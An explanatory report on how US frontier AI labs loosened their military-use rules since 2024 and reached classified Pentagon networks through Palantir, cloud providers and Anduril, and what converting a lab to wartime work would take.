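# Frontier AI labs' defense partnerships since 2024 and how fast they could turn the labs to wartime work

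## What would turning an AI lab to wartime work involve?

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main US ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. At the start of 2024, these companies mostly forbade military work or stayed away from it. By 2026, several of them were supplying the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025. In May 2026, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, listed eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, with new agreements to put AI on its classified networks, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute ‘bottleneck’ that could hinder AI proliferation*.

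It is less clear how much these ties would help in an emergency. If a large war began next month, say with China, what would have to happen to move a lab's chips and engineers from paying customers and the lab's own research to military work?

### Adoption and conversion

Adoption means a military uses a lab's models as a customer while the lab's other work continues. Conversion means the lab's own computing power or staff move from commercial or research work to military work. News about Pentagon contracts is nearly always about adoption.

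The difference depends on how labs use compute, meaning specialised chips and time on them. Training builds a model by running many thousands of chips together for weeks or months to adjust the numbers that make up the model. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests. A finished model is a very large file, so a lab can copy it to a data centre that somebody else owns and run it there. An army can therefore use a lab's best model every day without using the chips on which the lab is training the next one.

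Converting an AI lab to wartime work means moving its own chips and staff to military tasks, which is different from the military using its models more. Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips, with 60,000 training new models and 40,000 serving customers. A cloud company copies the lab's model into a classified data centre and sets aside 500 of its own chips there for military users. A year later, those users keep 5,000 of the cloud company's chips busy. Military adoption has grown tenfold, but the lab's 100,000 chips are doing the same work as before. Then a war starts and the military wants much more, so the lab halts a training run, turns 30,000 chips over to military planning and moves 200 engineers onto the job. The earlier growth in adoption is little guide to how long this conversion would take.

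Real arrangements have resembled the first half of that story. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude reached classified networks through a 2024 deal in which the software company Palantir and the cloud provider Amazon Web Services ran the secure systems that hosted it. It also explains how a commercial model can work with secrets it wasn't trained on. When an analyst types a question, the system searches a private library of documents the analyst is cleared to read and gives the model the relevant passages along with the question. The model writes an answer from them, and the system often wipes the session afterwards. This process doesn't retrain the model, so the military can use it without the lab's training chips and without showing the lab the documents.

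Military sales are harder to distinguish from conversion to wartime work when chips are scarce, because nobody can use a chip installed at a classified site for commercial work. But if that counted as conversion, every military sale would count. A more useful, narrower test is whether the lab stopped or shrank something it was already doing.

### Five requirements

A lab needs five things before its staff and chips can do military work: permission under its own rules, access to systems approved to hold military data, enough compute, people with the right clearances, and authority under a contract or law. A company can rewrite a usage policy in an afternoon, and a government in a hurry can sign a contract nearly as fast. Buildings, chips and background checks take longer, and they are probably the main source of uncertainty about a wartime shift.

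Permission is the company's consent, which the company states in its published policies and in the limits it writes into contracts. It also depends on what the staff will tolerate. The labs have loosened their rules a great deal since 2024.

Access is harder for outsiders to picture. The Pentagon grades cloud systems by Impact Level, according to how sensitive their data may be. The *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) contains the rules. It comes from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which sets security standards for the Pentagon's computer systems.

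| Impact Level | Data | Sharing hardware with other customers | Provider's staff with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public or low-sensitivity | Allowed | Any nationality |
| 4 | Controlled but unclassified | Allowed, with strong separation in software | US citizens, nationals and "US persons" (a category that takes in permanent residents) |
| 5 | More sensitive unclassified data, including national security systems | Government customers only; the separation rule is under review | As for Level 4 |
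| 6 | Classified, up to Secret | Dedicated infrastructure in a facility approved for classified work | US citizens only |

Anything classified above Secret falls under other rules. A system needs accreditation, or official approval, to hold data at a given level, and getting it takes two steps. DISA first assesses the cloud service and grants a provisional authorization. The military organisation that wants to use the service must then accept the risk to its own data and issue its own approval. At Level 4 and above, a part of the Pentagon must sponsor the service before the process can begin.

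Under the guide, DISA approves a particular service, not the company behind it. A lab that runs its model on another firm's approved cloud inherits that cloud's compliance, but the model service still needs its own approval, and none of this accredits the lab's own data centres. At Level 6, DISA also requires a closed environment whose whole infrastructure is physically separate from the provider's other systems, though it expects the equipment to be a close copy of the commercial version. A lab therefore couldn't turn a commercial cluster into a Secret one just by changing who may log in. Microsoft's classified cloud, for example, has three accredited regions more than 500 miles apart, a direct connection to the Pentagon's Secret network, and cleared US citizens to operate it, according to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*.

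The guide's requirements are less clear for Level 5. One passage allows software separation for unclassified services, but another, which a note marks as under review, requires physical separation from customers outside the federal government. If software separation is enough, a lab could isolate part of a shared cluster fairly quickly, but otherwise machines would have to be set aside for federal customers.

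Pentagon officials themselves complain about this friction. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, as saying in 2026 that he could not easily turn on other companies' models in classified systems because those systems "take a lot of work to integrate on". Stanley has called the approvals "bureaucratic roadblocks" and said his office is clearing them. The Pentagon sets these rules, so it could presumably shorten the paperwork in a war, but it could not speed up the construction of a secure building in the same way.

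Some wartime work doesn't involve secrets. A lab could use its chips to write software or sort supply records at lower security levels well before anyone had approved those chips for Secret data.

The United States as a whole has plenty of computing capacity. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the 2026 spending of America's biggest technology companies on compute clusters at about $670 billion, or some 2 percent of US GDP. Yet Stanley called compute "a bottleneck" for the military, since very little of that hardware sits where classified data may go. The Pentagon wants more of its own, and DefenseScoop reported that its budget request for fiscal year 2027 includes the construction of accredited data centres at several sites and a first fleet of AI chips to fill them. The Special Competitive Studies Project (2026), a technology and national security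 policy group, puts the total at nearly $30 billion, less than a twentieth of the companies' 2026 spending.

Adding computing capacity after a war has begun would be slow. In a letter urging the government to secure compute in advance, OpenAI argued that models improve over months while new compute takes much longer to field. OpenAI has an obvious commercial interest in that advice, but the difference in timing is hard to dispute. The Special Competitive Studies Project has proposed a Strategic Compute Reserve, under which the Pentagon would negotiate access to commercial data centres and certify them in peacetime so that they could switch to classified work in war. The proposal is modelled on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, a Cold War scheme that lets the Pentagon call on commercial airliners in a crisis. It treats capacity and security approval as a single problem, which seems right because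 chips in an unapproved building can't be used for classified work.

Some of a lab's staff would need security clearances, which the government grants after a background investigation and which let them see classified information. DISA requires staff who run a Level 6 service to hold at least a Secret clearance. Jobs whose effects reach across the government require a deeper investigation, and the provider must have at least five people who have passed it. The company also needs a clearance for its facilities, and the requirement for cleared personnel extends to top management. A lab does not have to clear everyone who contributes, because researchers can improve a model on the unclassified side and the finished file can then be moved to the classified side. A smaller group of cleared staff has to install the model there, connect it to military data and repair it when it fails, and a lab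 could run short of these people.

The authority that entitles the military to the labs' work has often been a prototype agreement, formally called an "other transaction", which falls outside the ordinary procurement rules. *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, says the two sides start from a "blank sheet of paper" and negotiate whatever terms they need. If the prototype succeeds and the original award was competitive, the Pentagon can go on to a production deal without a new competition. The Pentagon's commitments under such agreements grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024, and in March 2025 the secretary of defense made them the default for its software programmes. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all took on prototype work in July 2025 (Toh and Ayoub, *The Business of Military AI*, 2026).

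Because the parties write the terms of this kind of agreement from scratch, they could give the Pentagon a right to claim extra compute in a war or leave the matter out. GAO warns that this flexibility can also mean less oversight of costs. Without a suitable contract, the government would have to turn to law, above all the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president put defense orders ahead of a company's other business. The government could then compel a lab to take on the work without its permission, but the lab would still need accredited buildings and cleared engineers.

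### Project Maven and the position before 2024

Before 2024, the best-known test of these ties was a dispute over whether the Pentagon could use Google's AI. The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to apply AI to drone video, which it was collecting faster than its analysts could watch. Google signed a contract that September letting the Pentagon use its AI tools on the footage, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018).

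Once employees found out, about 4,000 of them signed a letter of protest to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in April 2018 (Castelino, 2018, *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*). They wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen people resigned the following month, according to FedScoop's *Reports*. On June 1 Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would let the contract lapse. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google would keep working on it until the 18-month term ended in March 2019, and had not promised to refuse other military AI contracts.

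*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's history of Project Maven, recounts that the Pentagon's Maven team kept using Google's algorithms after the contract ended, with another company maintaining them. This lasted until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped its Maven work. Palantir had meanwhile begun building a platform to display the project's data and detections. Its prototype beat the alternatives and became the Maven Smart System, the targeting and intelligence software through which AI labs' models later reached the military.

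A lab that withdraws can therefore deny the military its future models and the engineers who maintain the current ones, but the military may continue for some time to use software the lab has already delivered. The Maven episode is weaker evidence about conversion, because it was a small-scale case of adoption in which Google supplied image-recognition tools while the rest of its business carried on.

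Its effect on company rules lasted longer. After the protests, Google published AI principles that included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also grew wary of defense projects generally. It still took some defense work, and in 2022 it was one of four companies to win a share of a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion (Toh and Ayoub). The weapons pledge was still in force at the start of 2024, when OpenAI's usage policy also ruled out military work.

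## How did the labs' rules on military use change?

OpenAI was the first frontier lab to loosen its rules. Until January 10, 2024, its usage policy banned activity with a "high risk of physical harm" and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The version OpenAI published that day banned using the service to "harm yourself or others", gave "develop or use weapons" as an example, and dropped the reference to military work. OpenAI didn't announce the deletion, which The Intercept revealed in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*. The company said it wanted the policy to be clearer and more readable.

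An OpenAI spokesperson gave Verdict, a technology and business news site, a more specific reason. The company was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software that critical infrastructure relies on, and it was unclear whether the ban on military uses allowed this. That reason is plausible but doesn't explain the size of the change, since OpenAI could have made an exception for cybersecurity. Removing the whole category also made room for army logistics, paperwork and planning. The company would not tell The Intercept whether the rule against harm covered all military use, saying only that nobody, including a military, could use its models to develop weapons, injure people or destroy property.

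OpenAI's rule now depends on what the customer does instead of who the customer is. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, thought the new wording would let OpenAI support military operations as long as it stayed out of weapons development "narrowly defined". She considered that distinction disingenuous, because command systems are part of how weapons work. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, objected that OpenAI had moved the emphasis from safety to legality, and that much weapons work is legal.

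Anthropic kept its general rules and made exceptions for particular customers. In 2024, it announced in *Expanding access to Claude for government* that selected agencies could use Claude for "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis". Its examples were fighting human trafficking, spotting covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military action early enough for diplomacy. It kept its bans on disinformation, censorship, malicious hacking, and designing or using weapons. Anthropic said it made the exceptions because a policy written for the public doesn't fit governments' missions and legal powers. The exceptions applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2, a grade on Anthropic's scale of how dangerous a model could be.

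Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has a matching clause that lets the company tailor its restrictions by contract for certain government customers. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the policy what a given agency may do, because that depends on a contract they will probably never see.

Meta's rules work differently because it publishes its Llama models for anyone to download, so the licence is its main means of control. For Llama 3, Meta prohibited uses related to "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". In November 2024, Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg (2024), announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that US defense and national security agencies could use Llama, as could contractors such as Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Some uses were mundane, such as Oracle's tool for summarising aircraft maintenance documents, but Scale AI,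 a data company, was adapting Llama to plan operations and find adversaries' vulnerabilities. Clegg argued that some open model would become the world's standard, and that an American one would serve democracies better than a Chinese one.

Meta made an exception to its ban on military uses without rewriting the ban. The policy for Llama 4, released in 2025, still prohibits them, according to the copy at ScanCode LicenseDB, an archive of software licences. By September 2025, Meta was extending access to Llama to US allies and developing wearable equipment for soldiers with Anduril, according to its *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025).

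Of the promises the labs withdrew, Google's was the most explicit. Its 2018 pledge on weapons and surveillance was part of a list in its *AI Principles* of applications the company would not pursue. The weapons item also covered any other technology meant mainly to injure people or to directly help injure them. The pledge did not rule out all military work. On the day it came out, Google assured cloud customers that it would keep supporting the military within the new guidelines, for example on cybersecurity. The list ended with a warning that it "may evolve".

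Google removed the list on February 4, 2025. Two broader items on the list had covered technologies likely to cause overall harm and those whose purpose conflicts with international law. Google kept softer versions of both, committing to weigh benefits against risks and to stay consistent with international law and human rights. It did not replace the promises about weapons and surveillance. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the company instead offers "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms".

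Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, gave Google's reasons in *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that countries were competing to lead in it, and that democracies should win, with companies and governments working together on AI that "supports national security". They also said Google would consider whether a project needs custom research or relies on technology that is already widely available. This distinction matters for a wartime shift because custom research could take Google's engineers off other projects, whereas selling a finished model lets the buyer adopt existing technology.

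xAI has shown its position mainly through its dealings with the Pentagon. In February 2026 it agreed to let the military use its model Grok in classified systems for all lawful purposes, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). xAI also bid in a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone software. OpenAI limited its own part in that contest to translating voice commands into digital instructions and stayed out of drone control and target selection, as Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported.

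The labs' stated reasons leave out money. Hays (2024), in *The new 'land grab' for AI companies*, described firms under pressure to show returns on enormous spending, and a defense budget close to $1 trillion. Investors told her that defense work had become more respectable in Silicon Valley, and layoffs had made staff protest less of a threat. At least some of this probably mattered, though it doesn't show that the national security arguments were insincere.

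### The January 2026 memorandum

Until 2026, each lab largely decided for itself which military uses to allow. On January 9 of that year, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out to replace those decisions with a single standard in a memorandum titled *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until July 8, to add standard "any lawful use" language to every contract through which the department buys AI services.

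This order made "any lawful use" the policy for the whole Pentagon. According to thezvi's blog post *A Tale of Three Contracts*, which compares the labs' agreements, such explicit wording is unusual in defense contracts. The Pentagon's original contract with Anthropic didn't contain it.

An ordinary usage policy lets a company forbid legal uses of its product. "Any lawful use" removes that power and leaves the law as the only limit. The Pentagon's argument is about who should decide, and *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) recounts Under Secretary Emil Michael's objection to leaving the military's rules and policies to one company. But some of the relevant limits are the Pentagon's own policies, including its directive on autonomous weapons. Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026) reports that critics of OpenAI's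 later deal feared the Pentagon could change the provision on such weapons at will. OpenAI replied that its contract holds the Pentagon to the policies in force when the two sides signed.

Hegseth's deadline for new models probably matters more for speed. He wrote that the military could not work with models that are "months or years old", and he told the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office to arrange with vendors for users to get the latest models within 30 days of public release. Vendors' ability to do this was to be a "primary procurement criterion". He also set up a "Barrier Removal Board", which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into statute. He told officials to treat risk trade-offs "as if we were at war" and called for faster "reciprocity", in which one office accepts a security approval that another has already given.

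If the Pentagon can routinely install a new model within a month, then accreditation offices, cloud companies and labs will have practised much of what they would need to do in an emergency. But the 30 days start at public release, so the order gives the Pentagon no claim to stronger models that a lab is still testing. It also doesn't provide the chips needed to run a new model.

In the memorandum, Hegseth promised to expand the department's access to compute through partnerships with leading companies and to help set technical standards for new secure data centres. He did not ask labs to hand over chips they were already using for something else, and both of his deadlines are about adoption.

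The Pentagon had not yet released the new "any lawful use" contract language on February 3, when lawyers at the firm Covington reviewed the strategy (Lee, Barna and colleagues, 2026, *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy*). Companies negotiating that month therefore had only the phrase to respond to, with no public standard text. In October the Pentagon issued contract templates for a separate requirement from the administration, that AI models be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reported that each part of the department may adapt those templates to its own purchases. If the Pentagon treats "any lawful use" the same way, the limits could still vary from contract to contract.

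Similar language has spread to civilian agencies. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, proposed a clause that would give the government an irrevocable licence, for the length of the contract, to use a contractor's AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". The proposal did not define that phrase, according to Thompson Hine's *Government increases compliance obligations for contractors*. The agency has since released a final text, which the law firm Wiley covered in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

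### Were the rules ever the slow step?

OpenAI deleted its military ban in January 2024 but did not sign for classified networks until February 27, 2026. In July 2025, between those dates, the CDAO (2025), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office, announced the prototype awards to OpenAI and three other labs, worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic kept its ban on weapons and relaxed its rules only for selected agencies, but it reached classified networks first, through its 2024 deal with Palantir and Amazon Web Services. Published rules alone would have put OpenAI first, but Anthropic had partners whose systems the government had already approved.

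xAI's experience points the same way. It accepted the Pentagon's terms in full, but officials admitted that replacing Claude with Grok would be difficult and did not consider Grok as advanced or reliable, according to Engadget's *The US military will reportedly use Elon Musk's Grok AI*. OpenAI told Axios in mid-February that classified work would require a new or modified agreement, and it had one by the end of the month. After both companies had signed, thezvi wrote, Claude was still the only model on classified networks because theirs were not ready.

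Approvals for the underlying cloud take even longer. By late 2024, Microsoft had permission to offer OpenAI's models to defense agencies for use with less sensitive information. Hays reported that getting this permission had taken years of investment in specialised infrastructure.

One weakness of this evidence is that part of OpenAI's delay was voluntary. OpenAI said in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it had stayed out of classified work earlier because it did not feel its safeguards and systems were ready. Usage policies don't show this kind of reluctance, and a war might overcome it quickly. The comparison also involves very few companies, which differed in their partners and products as well as their rules.

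A ban can also cause delay indirectly. A lab that forbids military work has little reason to seek clearances for its engineers or accreditation for its services, so this slow preparation may not start until the ban is lifted. I think the rule changes of 2024 and 2025 mattered for the labs' own staff and model services because they let labs begin preparing in peacetime, but their effect on infrastructure is easy to overstate. Microsoft was already a major defense contractor and was reselling OpenAI's tools when OpenAI dropped its ban. Google won a share of the Pentagon's 2022 cloud contract despite its weapons pledge.

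The published rules hardly matter for converting a lab to wartime work. A usage policy restricts what customers may do with a model, but it does not prevent a lab's managers from halting a training run and giving the chips to the military. Similarly, the right to use a model for any lawful purpose does not include a right to more computing time or to the lab's researchers. The Pentagon would have to negotiate for those separately or compel the company to provide them.

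### Limits in contracts and in training

After a lab deletes a restriction from its public policy, its contracts with customers and the model's training can still limit military use. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, law professor Rozenshtein (2026) suggests that the government would find it harder to compel changes to the training than to the contract. If the Pentagon got Claude without Anthropic's contractual restrictions, the model itself would be the same and only the terms of sale would change. If the Pentagon also wanted Claude to stop refusing certain requests, Anthropic would have to retrain it, which looks much more like making a new product.

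Contract limits can change almost as fast as rules posted on a web page. OpenAI and the Pentagon added new language on domestic surveillance within days of signing their February agreement. But both sides have to agree to a change. Hegseth's order for "any lawful use" conflicted with restrictions that the Pentagon had earlier accepted from Anthropic, and Anthropic refused to drop them. This is the clearest case of a lab's rule impeding military use. The rule could do so because it was in a contract and the company was willing to lose the business.

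Developers also limit models through training, in which human raters score a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) documents that many developers say this is meant to make their models less likely to produce material that breaks their usage policies. Editing a policy does not remove the refusals that training produced. In 2026, more than two years after OpenAI dropped "military and warfare" from its usage policy, the consumer version of ChatGPT still declined to help rank targets for drone strikes, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026).

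The same investigation found contract text in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI for "mission models" with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the text was a draft and that the company rejected the wording. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. Either way, the request suggests that the Pentagon saw the refusals trained into OpenAI's models as an obstacle that new usage terms would not remove.

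Reducing a model's refusals takes much less compute than training a new model, but it still takes some, as well as researchers to do the work and test the result. If a lab moved those people and chips from other projects, meeting a demand for military use could involve a small wartime conversion. A lab that had already built a military version in peacetime could skip much of this work in a war.

### Who checks?

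Critics of the rule changes also doubt that the labs enforced the old rules. In 2023 OpenAI would not tell The Intercept whether it would apply its military ban to the Pentagon. Custom versions of ChatGPT on OpenAI's site suggested that US military personnel were already using it to speed up paperwork. Despite Meta's ban on military use, researchers with close ties to China's military adapted Llama 2 into a chatbot for analysing military data, according to heise online's *Metas Llama is used for military purposes*. Meta has no practical way to take back a model that somebody has downloaded.

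Critics have called the replacement rules vague. *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), from the privacy group EPIC, argued that Google's new language leaves room for weapons and surveillance. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America*, OpenAI restricted the "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which may permit any monitoring that a government has authorised, while Anthropic's limits on domestic surveillance had fewer exceptions.

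Anthropic has a team that monitors for violations and can suspend a customer's access. But the team can only monitor what the company can see, and another firm may be running the model on a classified network. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that when Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used the company's tools in a particular airstrike in Iran, he said he did not know.

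OpenAI tries to enforce its rules by running its own safety systems on the Pentagon deployment and keeping cleared employees involved. If this works as OpenAI describes, it is better than relying on written rules alone. Outsiders can't check, because the government blacked out the whole "System Oversight" section of the contract before releasing it. The papers The Intercept obtained on Google and xAI had no such section, but this is only weak evidence that those companies lack oversight, since the government had not yet released their agreements for classified networks.

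Some of the labs' critics agree with the Pentagon that companies should not be setting these limits. Khlaaf, who criticised OpenAI in 2024 for relaxing its policy, told The Intercept in 2026 that it was worrying to see private corporations decide matters of warfare that are a state's responsibility. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, calls the present system "regulation by contract" and considers it badly inadequate. Rozenshtein wants Congress to write the rules for military AI. Changing a statute would take longer than editing a lab's policy, so legal limits would be harder to drop in the first week of a war.

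## How do Palantir, Anduril and cloud companies bring lab models to the military?

To reach the military's classified users on its own, a lab would have to find a sponsor, get its service approved, win a contract and teach people an unfamiliar product. Most labs have left much of this to integrators, companies such as Palantir that build other firms' models into systems the military already uses. When Meta and Anthropic opened their models to US defense agencies in late 2024, both relied on contractors to handle the security and procurement requirements, according to *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*.

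The announcements of these partnerships sound much alike, but their results have been very different. One partnership put Claude into software that US forces were using in a war sixteen months later. Two others were with Anduril, a weapons maker. By late 2026, the first of these had produced a batch of prototype headsets and the second had produced no publicly known fielded system.

### From the lab to a classified user

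Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced a partnership in November 2024. Anthropic supplied its Claude 3 and 3.5 models. AWS supplied the cloud and SageMaker, an already accredited service for running machine-learning models. Palantir supplied its AI Platform (AIP), the software in which people use Claude, and an environment accredited at Impact Level 6, for data up to Secret. Claude had become available in AIP earlier that month, according to the companies' press release on Business Wire, *Anthropic and Palantir Partner to Bring Claude AI Models to AWS*.

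A copy of Claude runs inside Palantir's secure environment, and Palantir's software sends it requests. Suppose an intelligence analyst wants a summary of the past week's reports about one port. She types her question into the Palantir software she already uses. The software sends Claude the question and the relevant passages from files she is cleared to read, then displays the answer next to her maps and reports. She doesn't need an account with Anthropic.

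Smaller companies also help bring models to the military. According to German, Unstructured converts messy files, including obscure classified formats, into a form that software can search. Arize looks for errors in the systems that retrieve documents and in the applications built on them. Ask Sage sells an interface for querying several approved models, and 14,000 teams across 27 government agencies subscribed to it as of April 2026. A lab that wanted to work without integrators would have to do this work itself or find someone in the military to do it.

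The military pays Palantir under Palantir's contract, but Anthropic's terms still limit what people may do with Claude. In their 2024 announcement, the companies didn't explain how they divide the money or whose terms prevail if the two sets conflict. The question of whose terms prevail became practical in early 2026, when the Pentagon demanded the use of Claude for all lawful purposes. Metz reported in *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* that the Pentagon took the demand to Anthropic itself, so an agreement with Palantir evidently hadn't settled the matter. But by then Anthropic also had a pilot contract directly with the Pentagon, and outsiders can't easily tell which agreement covered which use.

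### Why Claude arrived first

Palantir and AWS were among a limited number of companies with Impact Level 6 accreditation, and Anthropic could use what they had already built. In the summer of 2024, Anthropic put some Claude models on GovCloud, AWS's service for US government customers, according to *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI*. By November, the models were in Palantir's Secret-level environment. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) remarked that companies that had already mastered the government's contracting requirements had a head start.

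Anthropic still had its head start in March 2026, when Metz wrote that people across the Pentagon were using its technology because of the link with Palantir, while Google, OpenAI and xAI were in the same pilot program but not yet in use on classified systems. Toh and Ayoub, writing the same month, listed both Claude and xAI's Grok as certified for classified use. Both accounts can be right, because certification permits an agency to run a model, but someone still has to connect it to the data and to the screens people use. xAI was apparently certified for classified systems before its model was in use on them.

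An accredited cloud was probably not enough by itself either. Microsoft had one and resold OpenAI's models, yet OpenAI reached classified users much later than Anthropic. Palantir put Anthropic's models in software that analysts and commanders already used. OpenAI's reluctance to do classified work also explains some of the delay.

### The Maven Smart System

The most important software was Palantir's Maven Smart System, a targeting and intelligence platform. Toh and Ayoub describe how Maven now draws on phone locations, social media, radar and infrared sensors, as well as video and satellite images. The Army has used it to see the battlefield on one display and to help find and choose potential targets. The military's regional commands have also expanded their use of it.

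Claude became one of the models in Maven. The Pentagon used it there to analyse intelligence data, according to BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The 2024 press release doesn't mention Maven. Its examples were sorting through large amounts of data, spotting trends and preparing documents, and its one concrete success story was an insurance company that had used Palantir's software and Claude to cut an underwriting process from two weeks to three hours. A lab that signs up with an integrator may not know at the start which of the integrator's products its model will end up in.

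Project Maven has become a "program of record", which means it has its own long-term funding in the defense budget. Toh and Ayoub found that the Pentagon plans to spend nearly $1.3 billion on the Maven Smart System through 2029, almost three times what it had budgeted in 2024. The Army also gave Palantir a contract in 2025 worth up to $10 billion for software that combines and analyses data, including AI tools. The Army hasn't committed to spending that much, but while the contract has room left, officials can place an order in days during an emergency instead of taking months to hold a competition.

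Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in October 2026 that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours with AI (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir sells this software, and Sankar was speaking about AI in general, so the figure doesn't show how much of the saving comes from a lab's model. If it is roughly right, however, the number of planning staff would no longer limit how many strikes a command could prepare, and requests to models could grow very quickly in a large war.

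### Routes without Palantir

A cloud company can also host a model for the military without an integrator. According to its announcement, Anthropic built a set of custom models called Claude Gov for national security customers, and agencies run them on AWS. The agency then has to supply the software around the model or hire someone to write it. The lab's researchers have to adapt and test the model, which takes some effort but also gives the lab practice for a larger shift to wartime work.

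Because anyone can download Meta's Llama models, a contractor can install them on approved machines without Meta running anything. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* names fourteen partners that were to build Llama into government systems, including Amazon, Microsoft, Palantir, Booz Allen and Lockheed Martin. Scale AI called its adapted version Defense Llama. The government's contracts for such products are with the contractors. This route requires the least work from a lab's staff, since Meta had already published the model.

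### OpenAI and Anduril: defense against drones

Anduril makes drones, interceptors and Lattice, software that links sensors and weapons and combines their data. In December 2024 Anduril and OpenAI announced a partnership to protect US and allied forces from drone attacks. Under the plan described in Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024), OpenAI would supply its models, and Anduril would supply its hardware and Lattice. The companies would train the models on Anduril's data on drone "threats and operations".

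Anduril and OpenAI wanted to improve how the military detects, assesses and responds to "potentially lethal aerial threats in real-time", according to their press release, ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024). An Anduril spokesperson told Defense One (2024) that the models would turn Lattice's data into something operators and analysts could use. A base under attack may have radar tracks and camera feeds on a dozen objects at once, and a person has very little time to work out which are dangerous. A model that could describe the situation in a sentence or two might help a good deal. The companies didn't describe OpenAI's models as controlling the interceptors.

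Anduril holds the government contracts. It was supplying hardware and software for the first phase of Replicator, a Pentagon program to field thousands of small drones quickly, according to Military Times' *Anduril, OpenAI join to boost counter drone tech for US bases, troops* (2024). It also had a $250 million contract for 500 of its Roadrunner anti-drone systems and a new $100 million award to expand Lattice's data network. Anduril had won these contracts by the week it announced its partnership with OpenAI, so they are not evidence that the military had bought anything from OpenAI.

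There is little evidence that OpenAI's partnership with Anduril has delivered a product. In October 2025 the Army picked Anduril as the winner of a competition for anti-drone fire control, the technology that directs weapons at incoming drones (Ames, 2025, *Army, DIU Select Anduril to Advance Next-Generation Counter-UAS Fire Control Capabilities*). OpenAI's models would be a natural fit for this work, but Anduril could win such a contest without them. Two years after the partnership was announced, there appears to be no public account of a military unit using a system that came out of it, though such a system may exist in secret.

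OpenAI has since entered another competition for drone prototypes in a similar way. The Pentagon launched a $100 million contest in January 2026 for software that lets commanders direct swarms of drones, and two of the defense companies it selected had partnered with OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). Applied Intuition, an autonomous-vehicle software company, led one of the entries. OpenAI supplies only the voice translation, and the other companies build everything that interacts with the drones.

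### Meta and Anduril: headsets for soldiers

Microsoft began working on a headset for the Army in 2018, years before Meta became involved. The goggles were meant to overlay digital information on a soldier's view, and the program was expected to be worth up to $22 billion. Soldiers who tried them complained that they were heavy and caused nausea, according to DefenseScoop's *Anduril redesigns tech for Army’s Soldier Borne Mission Command program* (2026). Anduril took over the program in 2025, shortly before the Army replaced it with a new one, in which Anduril competes with Rivet and Elbit Systems of America.

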